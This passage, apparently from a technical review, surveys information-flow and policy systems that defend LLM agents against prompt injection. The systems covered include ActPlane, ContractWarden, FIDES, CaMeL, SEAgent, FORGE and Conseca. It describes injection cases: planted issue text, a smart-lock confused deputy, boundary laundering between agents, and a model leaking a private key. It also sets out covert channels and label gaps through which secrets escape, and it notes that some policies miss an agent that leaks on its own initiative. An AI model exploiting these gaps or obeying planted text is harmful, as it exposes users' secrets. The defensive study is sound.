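ActPlane compiles the rules into a compact table for an eBPF program. eBPF is a Linux feature, also used by ContractWarden, for adding small, automatically checked programs to a running kernel. ActPlane stores each object's labels as 64 bits and propagates them by bitwise OR, and it can apply up to 128 rules at once. A compromised agent can't change rules that a privileged process loaded before the agent started, but it can add rules that restrict itself further.

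The rule about tests recognises the version-control program by name, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it would not match a different program with the same function. It also relies on the test program's name, so a successful exit shows only that a program called `pytest` reported success. The rule about secrets avoids this weakness because it applies to any program that has read the file, whatever its name.

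### Tests of ContractWarden

Cui and colleagues wrote 19 tests and ran each 30 times in random order. All 570 runs gave the expected result, judged by what the kernel returned and what happened to the files, not by the system's own log. In one test, as in the worked example, one task wrote a file and another read it. Others passed data through pipes and local sockets, sent data over connections opened before the secret was read, and reused the ID numbers of finished processes.

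Thirty passes on a test rule out only failure rates above about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The repetitions mainly guard against timing faults, since a kernel check with the same inputs normally gives the same answer. They provide little evidence about cases outside the 19 tests. For example, according to its description, ContractWarden updates labels for ordinary files when a process opens them, but none of the tests covers files that two processes already have open when a label changes. The system's own designers also created the tests, as ZTAC's designers did.

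To measure the overhead, the researchers timed loops that did almost nothing except open and read files. They ran the same loops under one fixed release of ActPlane. The table gives the median slowdown compared with the same machine without either system.

| Machine | Loop | ContractWarden | Frozen ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | Unprotected file | 12.0% | 33.4% |
| Virtual | Protected file | 12.9% | 61.0% |
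| Virtual | 14 assets | 12.3% | 52.4% |
| Physical | Unprotected file | 58.3% | 136.9% |
| Physical | Protected file | 61.5% | 170.7% |
| Physical | 14 assets | 35.8% | 179.0% |

The percentages are higher on the physical machine because it opens files much faster, so a similar amount of extra work takes up a larger share of the time. In a separate measurement on a newer kernel, a million file operations took 1,020 milliseconds instead of 765, or about a quarter of a microsecond more per operation. Most of the slowdown appeared before any protected file was involved. Loading ContractWarden alone added about 14%, and tracking a task with no restrictions brought the total to about 34%.

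An agent spends far more time waiting for a language model than opening files. Zheng and colleagues found that ActPlane with 32 rules slowed a replay of an agent's recorded tool calls by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. These figures come from a different machine and different workloads, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that the file loops greatly overstate the slowdown a user would notice. ContractWarden has no such measurement yet, and its tests did not time network use, starting processes or running several tasks at once.

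The frozen version of ActPlane also went through the 19 security tests, once each. It passed nine, failed three and partly met four. Two were unsupported, and one behaved differently by design. The causes included a missing check when data is sent over an existing connection and a lack of propagation through local sockets. Both matter for the damage bound because a process that has read a secret could use either gap to send it out. But Cui and colleagues warn against treating the ten results other than passes as general failures. They derived the tests from ContractWarden's aims, the tests leave out ActPlane's rules about the order of events, and a single run can't establish a pass rate. The comparison is better evidence about particular gaps in one version of ActPlane than about which system protects more.

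### What the labels leave unprotected

ContractWarden protects only the assets that somebody declares. If the developer declares the secrets file but forgets a copy in a backup directory, the agent can read the copy and send it anywhere. Declaring a whole directory helps protect files created there later, except those 32 or more levels below it. An asset wrongly set to `allow` is as exposed as a forgotten one. Unlike SELinux, which denies any access that no rule allows, ContractWarden adds protection to particular files. Its designers suggest combining it with a container or Landlock for everything else.

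Kernel labels also don't depend on what a file contains. A note that A wrote after reading the secrets file gets the label whether it contains the password or the word "done". A secret that reaches the agent some other way, such as in an unlabelled web page, gets no label.

A process can convey information by not writing. Denning's example is "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts with a nonzero value. Anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. A run-time system that passes on labels only when a write happens misses this flow. Denning showed that this flow can still be missed when two processes share the work, even if their labels can never be lowered. One remedy is to analyse the program before it runs, but this is hardly possible for commands that an agent generates while working.

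Changing a file's label can also leak information. If a file disappears from a user's view when its label rises, the disappearance is a signal. Stanford University's notes list other covert channels, including file locks and the exit value, a small number that a program returns when it ends. ContractWarden deliberately leaves a parent process unlabelled when a labelled child exits, because otherwise one command that accessed a secret would restrict the shell that started it. One of the 19 tests confirms this behaviour. As a result, the exit value reaches the parent without a label. Designers can usually only limit how much data passes through such channels, so a damage bound calculated from labels should allow for slow leaks.

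ContractWarden assumes that the kernel is sound and that the task has no administrator rights, and its labels would fail altogether if either assumption were wrong. It also doesn't cover every kind of device or every means of communication between processes.

### Labels that spread too far

Both systems apply labels even when they may be unnecessary, because an unnecessary label only blocks work, while a missing one may let a secret leak. ContractWarden assumes that a process influences every file it opens for writing. If the coding agent's test program reads the database password and then opens a log, a cache and a report for writing, all three acquire the ban on egress. A packaging program that later reads the cache also loses network access, even though the cache never contained anything secret. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this excessive spread of labels, known as over-tainting, but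 did not measure how often it blocks legitimate work.

The restriction is also hard to lift. A task can't remove its own labels, because if it could, a compromised agent would declare its data safe. Deleting the rule for an asset stops new labels but doesn't remove existing ones from running processes and files. Ending the task ends its processes, but the files they wrote may keep their labels. ContractWarden therefore can't safely reuse a finished task's bit in L, because the new task might inherit unrelated restrictions. L has only 64 positions, so a machine that runs agents all day could use them up.

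Declassification, the authorised removal or lowering of a label, would solve part of this. ContractWarden leaves it to future work and says that it needs a trusted mechanism outside the task. ActPlane lets the author of a rule clear that rule's labels, and its language can name a program whose use removes a label. Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which does not inherit the old labels. But the new process may receive the secret from its parent when it starts, so this is safe only if trusted code controls what passes between them.

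Even a trusted reviewer can make mistakes when declassifying information. For example, Stanford University's notes point out that a Microsoft Word file can retain deleted text in its undo history, and that words under black bars in a PDF can still be selectable.

The spread of labels causes an agent the most trouble in its runtime, which usually reads the output of shell commands through a pipe. Under ContractWarden's rules, a test that has read the secrets file passes its ban on network egress to the runtime through that pipe. If the runtime belongs to the labelled task, it can then no longer contact a model on a remote server, so the agent stops working after the first test run. ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations that would exempt the model's provider.

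ActPlane can exempt a chosen address, so the agent could continue. The messages that the runtime sends to the model would then include the password, along with the developer's request and the stranger's issue. The kernel has one set of labels for the whole runtime process, so it can't identify which of those messages came from the secrets file.

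## Labels that follow data through the agent's context

The kernel has one set of labels for the whole runtime, but the runtime handles each message separately, so it can label the developer's request, the stranger's issue and the test output individually. The runtime loses this precision once the model reads all three together.

### Why everything in the context shares one label

A language model computes each word of its output from everything in its context. Nobody can reliably tell which message led to a particular word, so the safe assumption is that any output may depend on the whole context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system built on this assumption.

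A FIDES label has two parts. Integrity (I) is either trusted or untrusted, and secrecy is the set of people who may read the data (R). When FIDES joins two labels, the result is untrusted if either part is, and only people who may read both pieces of data may read the combination:

(I₁, R₁) ⊔ (I₂, R₂) = (I₁ ⊔ I₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The label of the context is the join of the labels of all its messages. For the coding agent, it would change like this:

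| Message | Label of the message | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| The stranger's issue | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, anyone may read |
| Test output that includes the database password | Trusted, only the developer may read | Untrusted, only the developer may read |

After the third message, everything the model writes is labeled untrusted and for the developer only, even if it is just the word "done". Costa and colleagues cite earlier work that can justify a looser label by finding the few messages that influenced an answer and regenerating the answer from those alone, but FIDES keeps the more cautious rule.

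### The check before each tool call

FIDES applies the labels at four points in the agent loop:

1. The planner, the part of the runtime that decides what to send to the model, adds the newest message to the history and joins its label to the history's label.
2. FIDES gives the model's reply the joined label of everything the model has just read.
3. If the reply asks for a tool call, FIDES compares the labels on the call and its arguments with a policy. It runs the tool only if the labels satisfy the policy.
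4. FIDES labels the tool's result with the join of the labels on the call and on all the data the tool may have read.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. An integrity policy allows a call with consequences, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. A confidentiality policy allows a call to send data only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data. After the three messages in the table, either policy alone would stop the coding agent from posting its comment.

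The confidentiality policy does not prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked agent can't send data to people who aren't allowed to read it. On its own, the integrity policy lets an agent disclose secrets as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted. FIDES treats such a disclosure as intended by the user.

The fourth step requires knowing what a tool may read. This is easy for a tool that fetches one issue, but a shell command could read any of the developer's files, so the only safe label for its output is the strictest label on the laptop.

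FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices, such as which tools it calls and in what order. Denning's example of a program that reveals a value by not writing shows the same gap. Closing it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

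### Hiding data from the planner's model

With these checks alone, an agent loses most of its useful tools as soon as it reads a stranger's text. FIDES therefore hides such text from the model where it can. When part of a tool's result has a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the context keeps its old label.

The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES fills in the content just before the tool runs. The decision to make the call is then trusted even though the argument isn't, so a policy can, for example, require a trusted recipient for a message but accept untrusted text.

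Some tasks need a model to read the hidden text. For these, FIDES has a second, quarantined model with no access to tools, an idea that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Costa and colleagues work through examples with an email assistant:

| Task | What the planner's model must learn from the emails | How FIDES does it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the top three emails | Nothing | It passes the variable to the messaging tool |
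| Send a summary of them | Nothing | The quarantined model writes a summary into a new variable, which FIDES passes on |
| Create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting | Yes or no | The quarantined model answers yes or no, then puts the details into a variable |

In the last case, one bit of untrusted information reaches the planner's model. FIDES can record the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text. An attacker can still choose the answer and the details of the meeting, but can't make the agent do anything except create an event.

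The coding agent's main job does not fit this scheme. To fix a bug, the model has to read its description, and an answer from a short list cannot replace that description. FIDES lets the model open a variable, but doing so makes the context untrusted, and the integrity policy then blocks later consequential tool calls.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker plants text to make the agent do something for them. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and averaged five runs. The basic planner in the table shows the model every tool result directly. The injection counts exclude cases that the researchers inspected by hand and judged not to be real successes. The other columns give the share of tasks completed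 when there was no attack.

| Planner | Policy checks | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks account for the complete protection, since the basic planner also reaches zero successful attacks with them. Hiding data mainly lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average across the four settings, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. It did worse only on travel tasks, many of which use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted data. Hiding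 data therefore gained nothing there, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

Some of the remaining loss is intended. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on the content of the data, compared with 10% or less in the other settings. For instance, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker tries to achieve with an injection.

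The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. A company would have to label its data without a list of the attacks. Costa and colleagues also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers because few AgentDojo tasks needed it, so the results provide no evidence about that part of the design.

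Hiding data can also lead a model to make decisions based on poor evidence. One task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines, and the model changed the password because one amount looked large. The benchmark counted this as a success and the agent broke no policy, but the model had not read the relevant text.

### CaMeL's separation of plan and data

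CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further and keeps tool results away from the planning model altogether. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, a privileged model reads only trusted text such as the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. If the developer asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of the newest issue, the plan might be:

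```python
issue = read_newest_issue()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this bug report", issue)
send_message("colleague@example.com", summary)
```

Text in the issue can change the summary and may affect which branch the program takes, but it can't add a line to the program. The privileged model wrote all the branches in advance.

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values inside it. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give a family member access to the front door, using an ID number from a recent message. An attacker had added text to that message, and the agent followed the correct plan but used the attacker's number.

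For such cases, CaMeL's interpreter also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy function that can refuse the call based on those tags. CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's tokens, they describe data and give no right to use anything. A policy could refuse any ID number that comes from an untrusted message, but the owner's honest request would then fail too, because the number it needs has the same source.

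According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the guarantee holds only if the quarantined model controls no part of the plan. This excludes tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, as is usually the case in debugging.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering, in which a model first removes the tools that a task seems not to need. It was also much more secure than two methods that rely on how the prompt presents untrusted text. The drop in completed tasks was comparatively small.

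### Labels lost between agents

When one agent calls another as a tool, the called agent takes the message as its user's request, so any untrusted text the first agent puts in the message is treated as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

The demonstration used three agents, each protected by CaMeL without any data-flow policies. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Text planted in the database did not affect the plans of the coordinator or the database agent. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model read the planted text as part of its instructions and added an email to an outside address.

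The problem extends beyond that arrangement. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, if any tool in a system of two or more such agents returns untrusted data, the system cannot guarantee that outside text won't change its overall plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries trusted instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The other carries data with its labels, which that model never sees. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are so close that the three-agent demonstration is better evidence of the flaw than the benchmark. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest of the five models tested.

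### Checks and proofs about whole plans

Because CaMeL's plan is a program, other software can examine it before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the plan into a finite set of states and checks every possible path through them against rules, such as a rule that the recipient of a message must never come from untrusted data. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can write a new plan. Rules can also require something to happen eventually, such as closing every ticket the agent opens, which a check on single calls can't express. CaMeLoT simplifies loops in a way that may reject some safe plans, and it can't check rules that depend on actual values until the plan runs.

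*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a small formal language and proves noninterference, meaning that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value labelled as trusted.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that noninterference is too strict when applied to secrets. Take an assistant that answers meeting requests from anyone with the user's free times. It discloses private data, as the user wants, but noninterference would count every reply as a leak. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. If Leaks(X) is the set of pairs of secret values that an attacker can tell apart by observing X, the agent is secure when

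Leaks(agent) ⊆ Leaks(reference agent).

The main theorem is that every plan is secure in this sense if the runtime withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them. If the runtime waits until just before the agent reads a secret, the agent can still leak what it remembered from an earlier session. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes that each injection causes a single call and that whether the model obeys follows a schedule fixed in advance.

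The theorem covers only leaks, and only for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. It doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent, which chooses each call as it goes. Dongol also points out that a system that refuses every call passes the test.

### SEAgent's graph of agents, tools and databases

Ji and colleagues built a system called SEAgent that labels the sources of data instead of individual messages. Somebody assigns the labels before the agents start, and they don't change while the agents run:

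| Labelled item | Properties |
|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on (local, external or physical); whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its results are trusted; whether they are personal |
| Agent | Whether it comes from a verified source |
| Database that agents search for background information | Whether its contents are trusted; whether they are personal |

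During each task, SEAgent builds a graph with a node for each user, agent, database and tool call, and adds an arrow whenever information passes between nodes. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the paths in the graph against its policies to decide whether to deny the call, ask the user or allow it. More specific policies take priority, and SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy.

The policy against confused deputies looks roughly like this:

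```
Goal  deny
Path  agent:$SENDER -> * -> tool:$TARGET
Rule  SENDER.integrity == "UNFILTERED" AND TARGET.sensitivity != "LOW"
```

`UNFILTERED` is the label for anything unverified, and the asterisk stands for any nodes in between. Ji and colleagues illustrate the policy with a home where the user installs a web-search agent from an unknown publisher. The search agent can't open the front door, but its hidden instructions make it ask the smart-lock agent to open it. The smart-lock agent is the confused deputy, and a check on it alone would pass because it is a trusted agent using its own tool. In SEAgent's graph, the path to the door starts at an unverified agent, so SEAgent blocks the call.

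After each task, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' contexts, because otherwise an old web search would count against every later action. When a new request depends on earlier work, a separate model selects the relevant past entries. SEAgent adds those entries to the new context and restores their connections in the graph, so the stored text stays linked to its origin.

### SEAgent's test results

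On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.82% against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT, and 0% against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions, attacks succeeded 7% to 80% of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack, and 0% against SEAgent.

These results depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels for the benchmarks' tools, and people corrected them. The policies also fit the tests closely. For example, all of InjecAgent's data-theft attacks send the data by email, and SEAgent's policy against data theft names the email tool. SEAgent's other policies might stop a theft by another route, but only if the instruction came from a source labelled as untrusted.

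Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure SEAgent's effect on useful work. The table shows the percentage of correct tool calls and how often SEAgent misclassified a legitimate task as an attack.

| Tools needed for the task | Unprotected agent | SEAgent | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

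Both false alarms occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment. The coding agent similarly reads a stranger's issue and then writes a comment, which SEAgent would block if the comment tool had a moderate or high sensitivity label. The false alarm rate is therefore low partly because few API-Bank tasks combine reading untrusted content with taking sensitive actions. In a second test, with the memory component on, SEAgent averaged 68.29% correct, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent.

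The evidence for teams of agents is weaker. SEAgent completed more tasks than the baseline in simulated travel and mortgage offices. But the researchers ran these tests without labels or policies because the tools were simulated, so the results don't measure how much work the policies would block. The researchers tested the defence against confused deputies only in the smart-lock case.

### Agents that need no prompting

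SEAgent's design assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile outside input prompts them to. It also assumes that an agent working alone is trustworthy, although third-party agents in a team may not be. The 0% attack rates were measured under these assumptions, so they are not evidence about an agent with aims of its own.

Three of SEAgent's four policies apply only when a path starts at an untrusted source. If the smart-lock agent decided to open the door without outside influence, no policy would match and SEAgent would allow the call. The email policy would still work, because it depends on what the agent has read and not on who influenced it. An administrator could label the agent itself as unverified, but SEAgent would then deny it every tool above low sensitivity.

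FIDES has the same division. Its confidentiality policy restricts any agent, while its integrity policy does not restrict an agent that has read nothing untrusted. CaMeL relies on its privileged model to write an honest plan. A check like CaMeLoT's could reject a harmful plan regardless of why the model wrote it, but only if someone has written a rule against that harm.

### Two secrecy rules tested in FORGE

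*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system whose tests also involve the choice between rules that depend on outside influence and rules that don't. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that links each event to those that may have influenced it. Its policies are written in Datalog, a logic language that can follow these links over any number of steps.

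One policy is a strict secrecy hierarchy, which applies the Bell–LaPadula rules ("no read up" and "no write down") to the files the agent reads and the people it emails. The other, called toxic flow, lets the agent read everything. It blocks an email to an outsider only if untrusted input and sensitive data have both influenced it:

```
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
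```

The first line passes the untrusted label from one event to the next, and a similar line does the same for secrets. For an agent with a higher clearance than the outsider it writes to, the policies give these results:

| What has influenced the email | Strict hierarchy | Toxic flow |
|---|---|---|
| Only public, trusted data | Blocked | Allowed |
| Untrusted input | Blocked | Allowed |
| Sensitive data | Blocked | Allowed |
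| Untrusted input and sensitive data | Blocked | Blocked |

The toxic-flow rule allows far more work than the strict hierarchy, but it also lets an agent send secrets to an outsider as long as nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. It therefore offers no protection against an agent that leaks on its own initiative. The strict hierarchy protects against such leaks, but it stops a highly cleared agent from sending an outsider even a public price list.

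Palumbo and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini with one attack and one harmless task. In the attack, a document contained instructions to send top-secret data to an outsider. The harmless task was to email a summary of an internal report to a colleague. They ran five trials each for the strict hierarchy at two clearance levels, toxic flow, and a prompt that told the agent not to leak data. The prompt failed in all five trials. The three enforced versions stopped the attack and completed the harmless task every time, although runs took an average of 7.6 to 11.1 seconds instead of 5.3.

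Five trials of each version is a very small sample. But more trials of the same two scenarios would not show which policy is better, because the policies treat every email in those scenarios the same way.

A larger test concerned the integrity rule. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce FIDES's policy on AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, in five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. They compared it with a policy of their own that asks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. That policy can allow a call even when the context contains untrusted text. In the version where AgentDojo also repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, the outcomes were:

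| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks scored as successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Origin of each action and target | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The 33.2% comes from a standard agent without FIDES's planner or hidden variables, so it does not measure FIDES's performance. That agent is closer to Costa and colleagues' basic planner with policy checks, which also failed to complete many tasks because of the checks. The comparison suggests that a single label for the whole context is often too crude to base decisions on, and that checking where each argument came from can recover many tasks with little loss of security.

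### Data-flow rules inside a database

All these systems must identify untrusted data when it enters the context. A database can store each row's trust status. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes that databases enforce data-flow rules themselves, whatever agent or program sends the query.

FlowGuard gives every database row a mark that shows whether it has passed a check, such as human review. Rows that users or agents write start unmarked. When an agent runs a query, FlowGuard drops any result that draws on an unmarked row. In the paper's example, an agent summarises a shop's products, and a merchant has put instructions to delete a table of users into a product description. The row with that description is unmarked, so the merchant's text never reaches the model.

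FlowGuard rewrites the query before the database runs it. This lets it enforce rules that ordinary access control can't express, because they depend on how a query combines data. For example, a rule can let the public see statistics about a group but drop any figure based on fewer than three people.

In early tests with one simple rule, most queries took about as long as they did without it. Summers and colleagues measured only speed, not protection against injection, which depends on how good the check behind the mark is. FlowGuard covers only what happens inside the database. If the agent copies a result into an email, another system has to carry the label, and Summers and colleagues leave linking the two systems to future research.

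## Persistent global policies and policies written for one task

Every mechanism described so far needs somebody to write its rules and decide how long they last. Rules that stay in force for years are hard for an attacker to undermine, but they can't account for what the user wants today. Rules written for a single request can reflect what the user wants, but they have to be written correctly every time, usually with a language model.

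### What makes a policy persistent

An administrator who deploys Claude Code across a company can put rules in its managed settings, which users can't override. Such rules are persistent if they have four properties:

| Property | What could happen without it | Managed settings in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| In force before the agent starts | The agent reads a stranger's text before any rule applies | Yes |
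| Stored where the agent can't write | The agent edits its own rules | Yes, as long as the agent has no administrator rights |
| Applied to every tool and child process | The agent uses a route that the rules leave open | Only in part |
| Unchanged by a new session | The agent leaves a file today that does harm under looser rules next week | Yes |

The third property is the hardest to achieve, because neither Claude Code's permission rules nor its sandbox covers every route.

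In ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues base a rule's authority on when it is loaded. Rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts have higher authority, whether a person or another agent wrote them. Rules that the agent later adds for itself only help a cooperative agent keep to its plan, because an attacker who controls the agent can choose not to add any.

The main argument for a persistent policy is that nothing the agent reads can change it. An issue filed by a stranger may lead the model to treat publishing the secrets file as part of fixing a bug, but the kernel will still enforce the rule it loaded earlier.

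### The same action in two tasks

Adam and colleagues at Brown University argue that no fixed policy can suit every task. In their example, a developer asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. If the file only switches on error reports, publishing it is harmless. If it contains a private key, the agent leaks the key by doing two things the developer asked for. They saw Claude 4.5 Haiku leak a key this way.

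A fixed policy that forbids network access could prevent the leak, but it would also stop the developer from publishing anything. Adam and colleagues are sure that users would quickly disable it, though they give no data on how often this happens. A company can use managed settings to keep users from disabling the policy, but the developer still couldn't publish.

The argument against persistent policies is strongest for rules that treat each action separately. A persistent rule can also depend on history, as in ContractWarden, where a process loses network access only after it reads a declared secret. That rule would stop the leak and allow the harmless case, but only if someone had checked the configuration files and declared the ones containing keys as secrets.

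### Code analysis and small sandboxes

The Brown group's remedy lets each tool call have its own limits. It works in four steps:

1. A tool's developer runs an automated analysis of the tool's code. The analysis considers every possible run and lists the tool's effects, such as writing files or contacting the network. This list is the tool's synopsis.
2. The developer wraps the code behind each effect in a small sandbox, which receives its limits as an argument of the call.
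3. A second analysis confirms that the effects go through sandboxes and that no code changes the limits on the way.
4. Before each call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the current policy. It either refuses the call or sends it with suitable limits.

The analysis can reveal effects that a tool's description omits. In one example, a tool for writing files also sends the size of each file to an outside server. The synopsis includes this network access, so a policy for confidential code can refuse the tool. The analysis can't determine which path a future call will use, so without the sandbox, a policy that permits writing only in the project would have to refuse the tool altogether.

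Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on recorded sessions from three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful variant. One scenario involved the configuration file on GitHub. The fixed sandbox in the comparison was Anthropic's.

| Protection | Harmless variants allowed | Harmful variants blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
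| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a change to the shell's start-up file that the user had asked for, and it let the key through because the network was open. But the researchers chose the scenarios, and the prototype received a suitable policy for each prompt from what they call an oracle. The test therefore supports their way of enforcing changing policies, but they only assumed a source for those policies.

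The design also depends on tool developers to add the sandboxes. The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, and the researchers expect more wrong refusals for Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse. A refusal late in a task can leave earlier changes half finished.

### What 64 projects ask of their agents

Zheng and colleagues' study of instruction files helps show how often a rule depends on the task. They divided 84 files from 64 popular code repositories into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

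| What a check would have to examine | Share of the policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| A single event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

A system could observe the last three groups, which contain 1,127 statements, or 83% of the policies. Only 26.4% of these were complete as written. Another 64.2% needed knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "all the tests", and 9.4% needed knowledge of the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change.

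A language-model pipeline extracted the statements and gave each one four labels: whether it was a policy, its topic, what a check would have to examine, and what context it needed. A script confirmed that the extracts matched the files word for word and left nothing out, and separate Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the results. Human annotators then reviewed a sample of 100 statements and judged the labels correct. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Distinguishing project context from task context also takes judgement, and the study does not report how often annotators agreed on it.

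Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents should write the detailed rules, since they have already read the project. But their figures also support persistent policies. For example, the command that runs all the tests will usually be the same next week, so somebody can look it up once and keep the rule. Including such rules, about 91% of the observable policies need nothing from the current task. That share is probably too high for agents' work in general, because people use instruction files for standing rules and put one-off conditions in the request.

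Detailed rules are cheap to write. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated all 607 policies that concerned events into ActPlane rules, at about three cents each. All of them compiled, though two needed a second attempt. A rule that compiles may still not mean what the project's authors intended. In a separate test with rules written by Claude Opus 4.6, 17 of 18 false alarms came from rules that were too broad.

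### Conseca's policies from trusted context

Some work has no fixed purpose to derive rules from. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, which uses a language model to write a new policy for every request. This model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. It never receives the emails or files that the agent reads later, so text in them can't influence the policy.

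For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable and why. One of their examples is a request from a user named Alice to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones:

| Tool | Allowed | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Yes | Alice is the sender, the recipient has a work address, and the subject contains "urgent" | The task requires urgent replies |
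| Delete email | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy, which stays the same until the task ends. When the code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. Developers can also ask the user to approve the policy before work begins.

Such rules are easy to get wrong. In the example as printed, the condition for the recipient checks that the address contains the company's domain but not that it ends with that domain, so some outside addresses would pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler rule language that avoids complicated text patterns.

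They tried Conseca on 20 office tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, five times each:

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Inappropriate forwarding blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The forwarding test used one planted email with an instruction to forward messages about security problems. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The result illustrates the idea well, but a test with one email doesn't show how many attacks Conseca would stop.

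Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge two basic limitations. The policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and the model can't foresee actions that depend on data it may not read. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the model has to write the policy without knowing what the email says. Trusting more context would help, but it would also give attackers more ways to influence the policy. Their prototype trusts file names, for example, and strangers choose many of the file names in a downloaded project.

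### Progent's policies that change during a task

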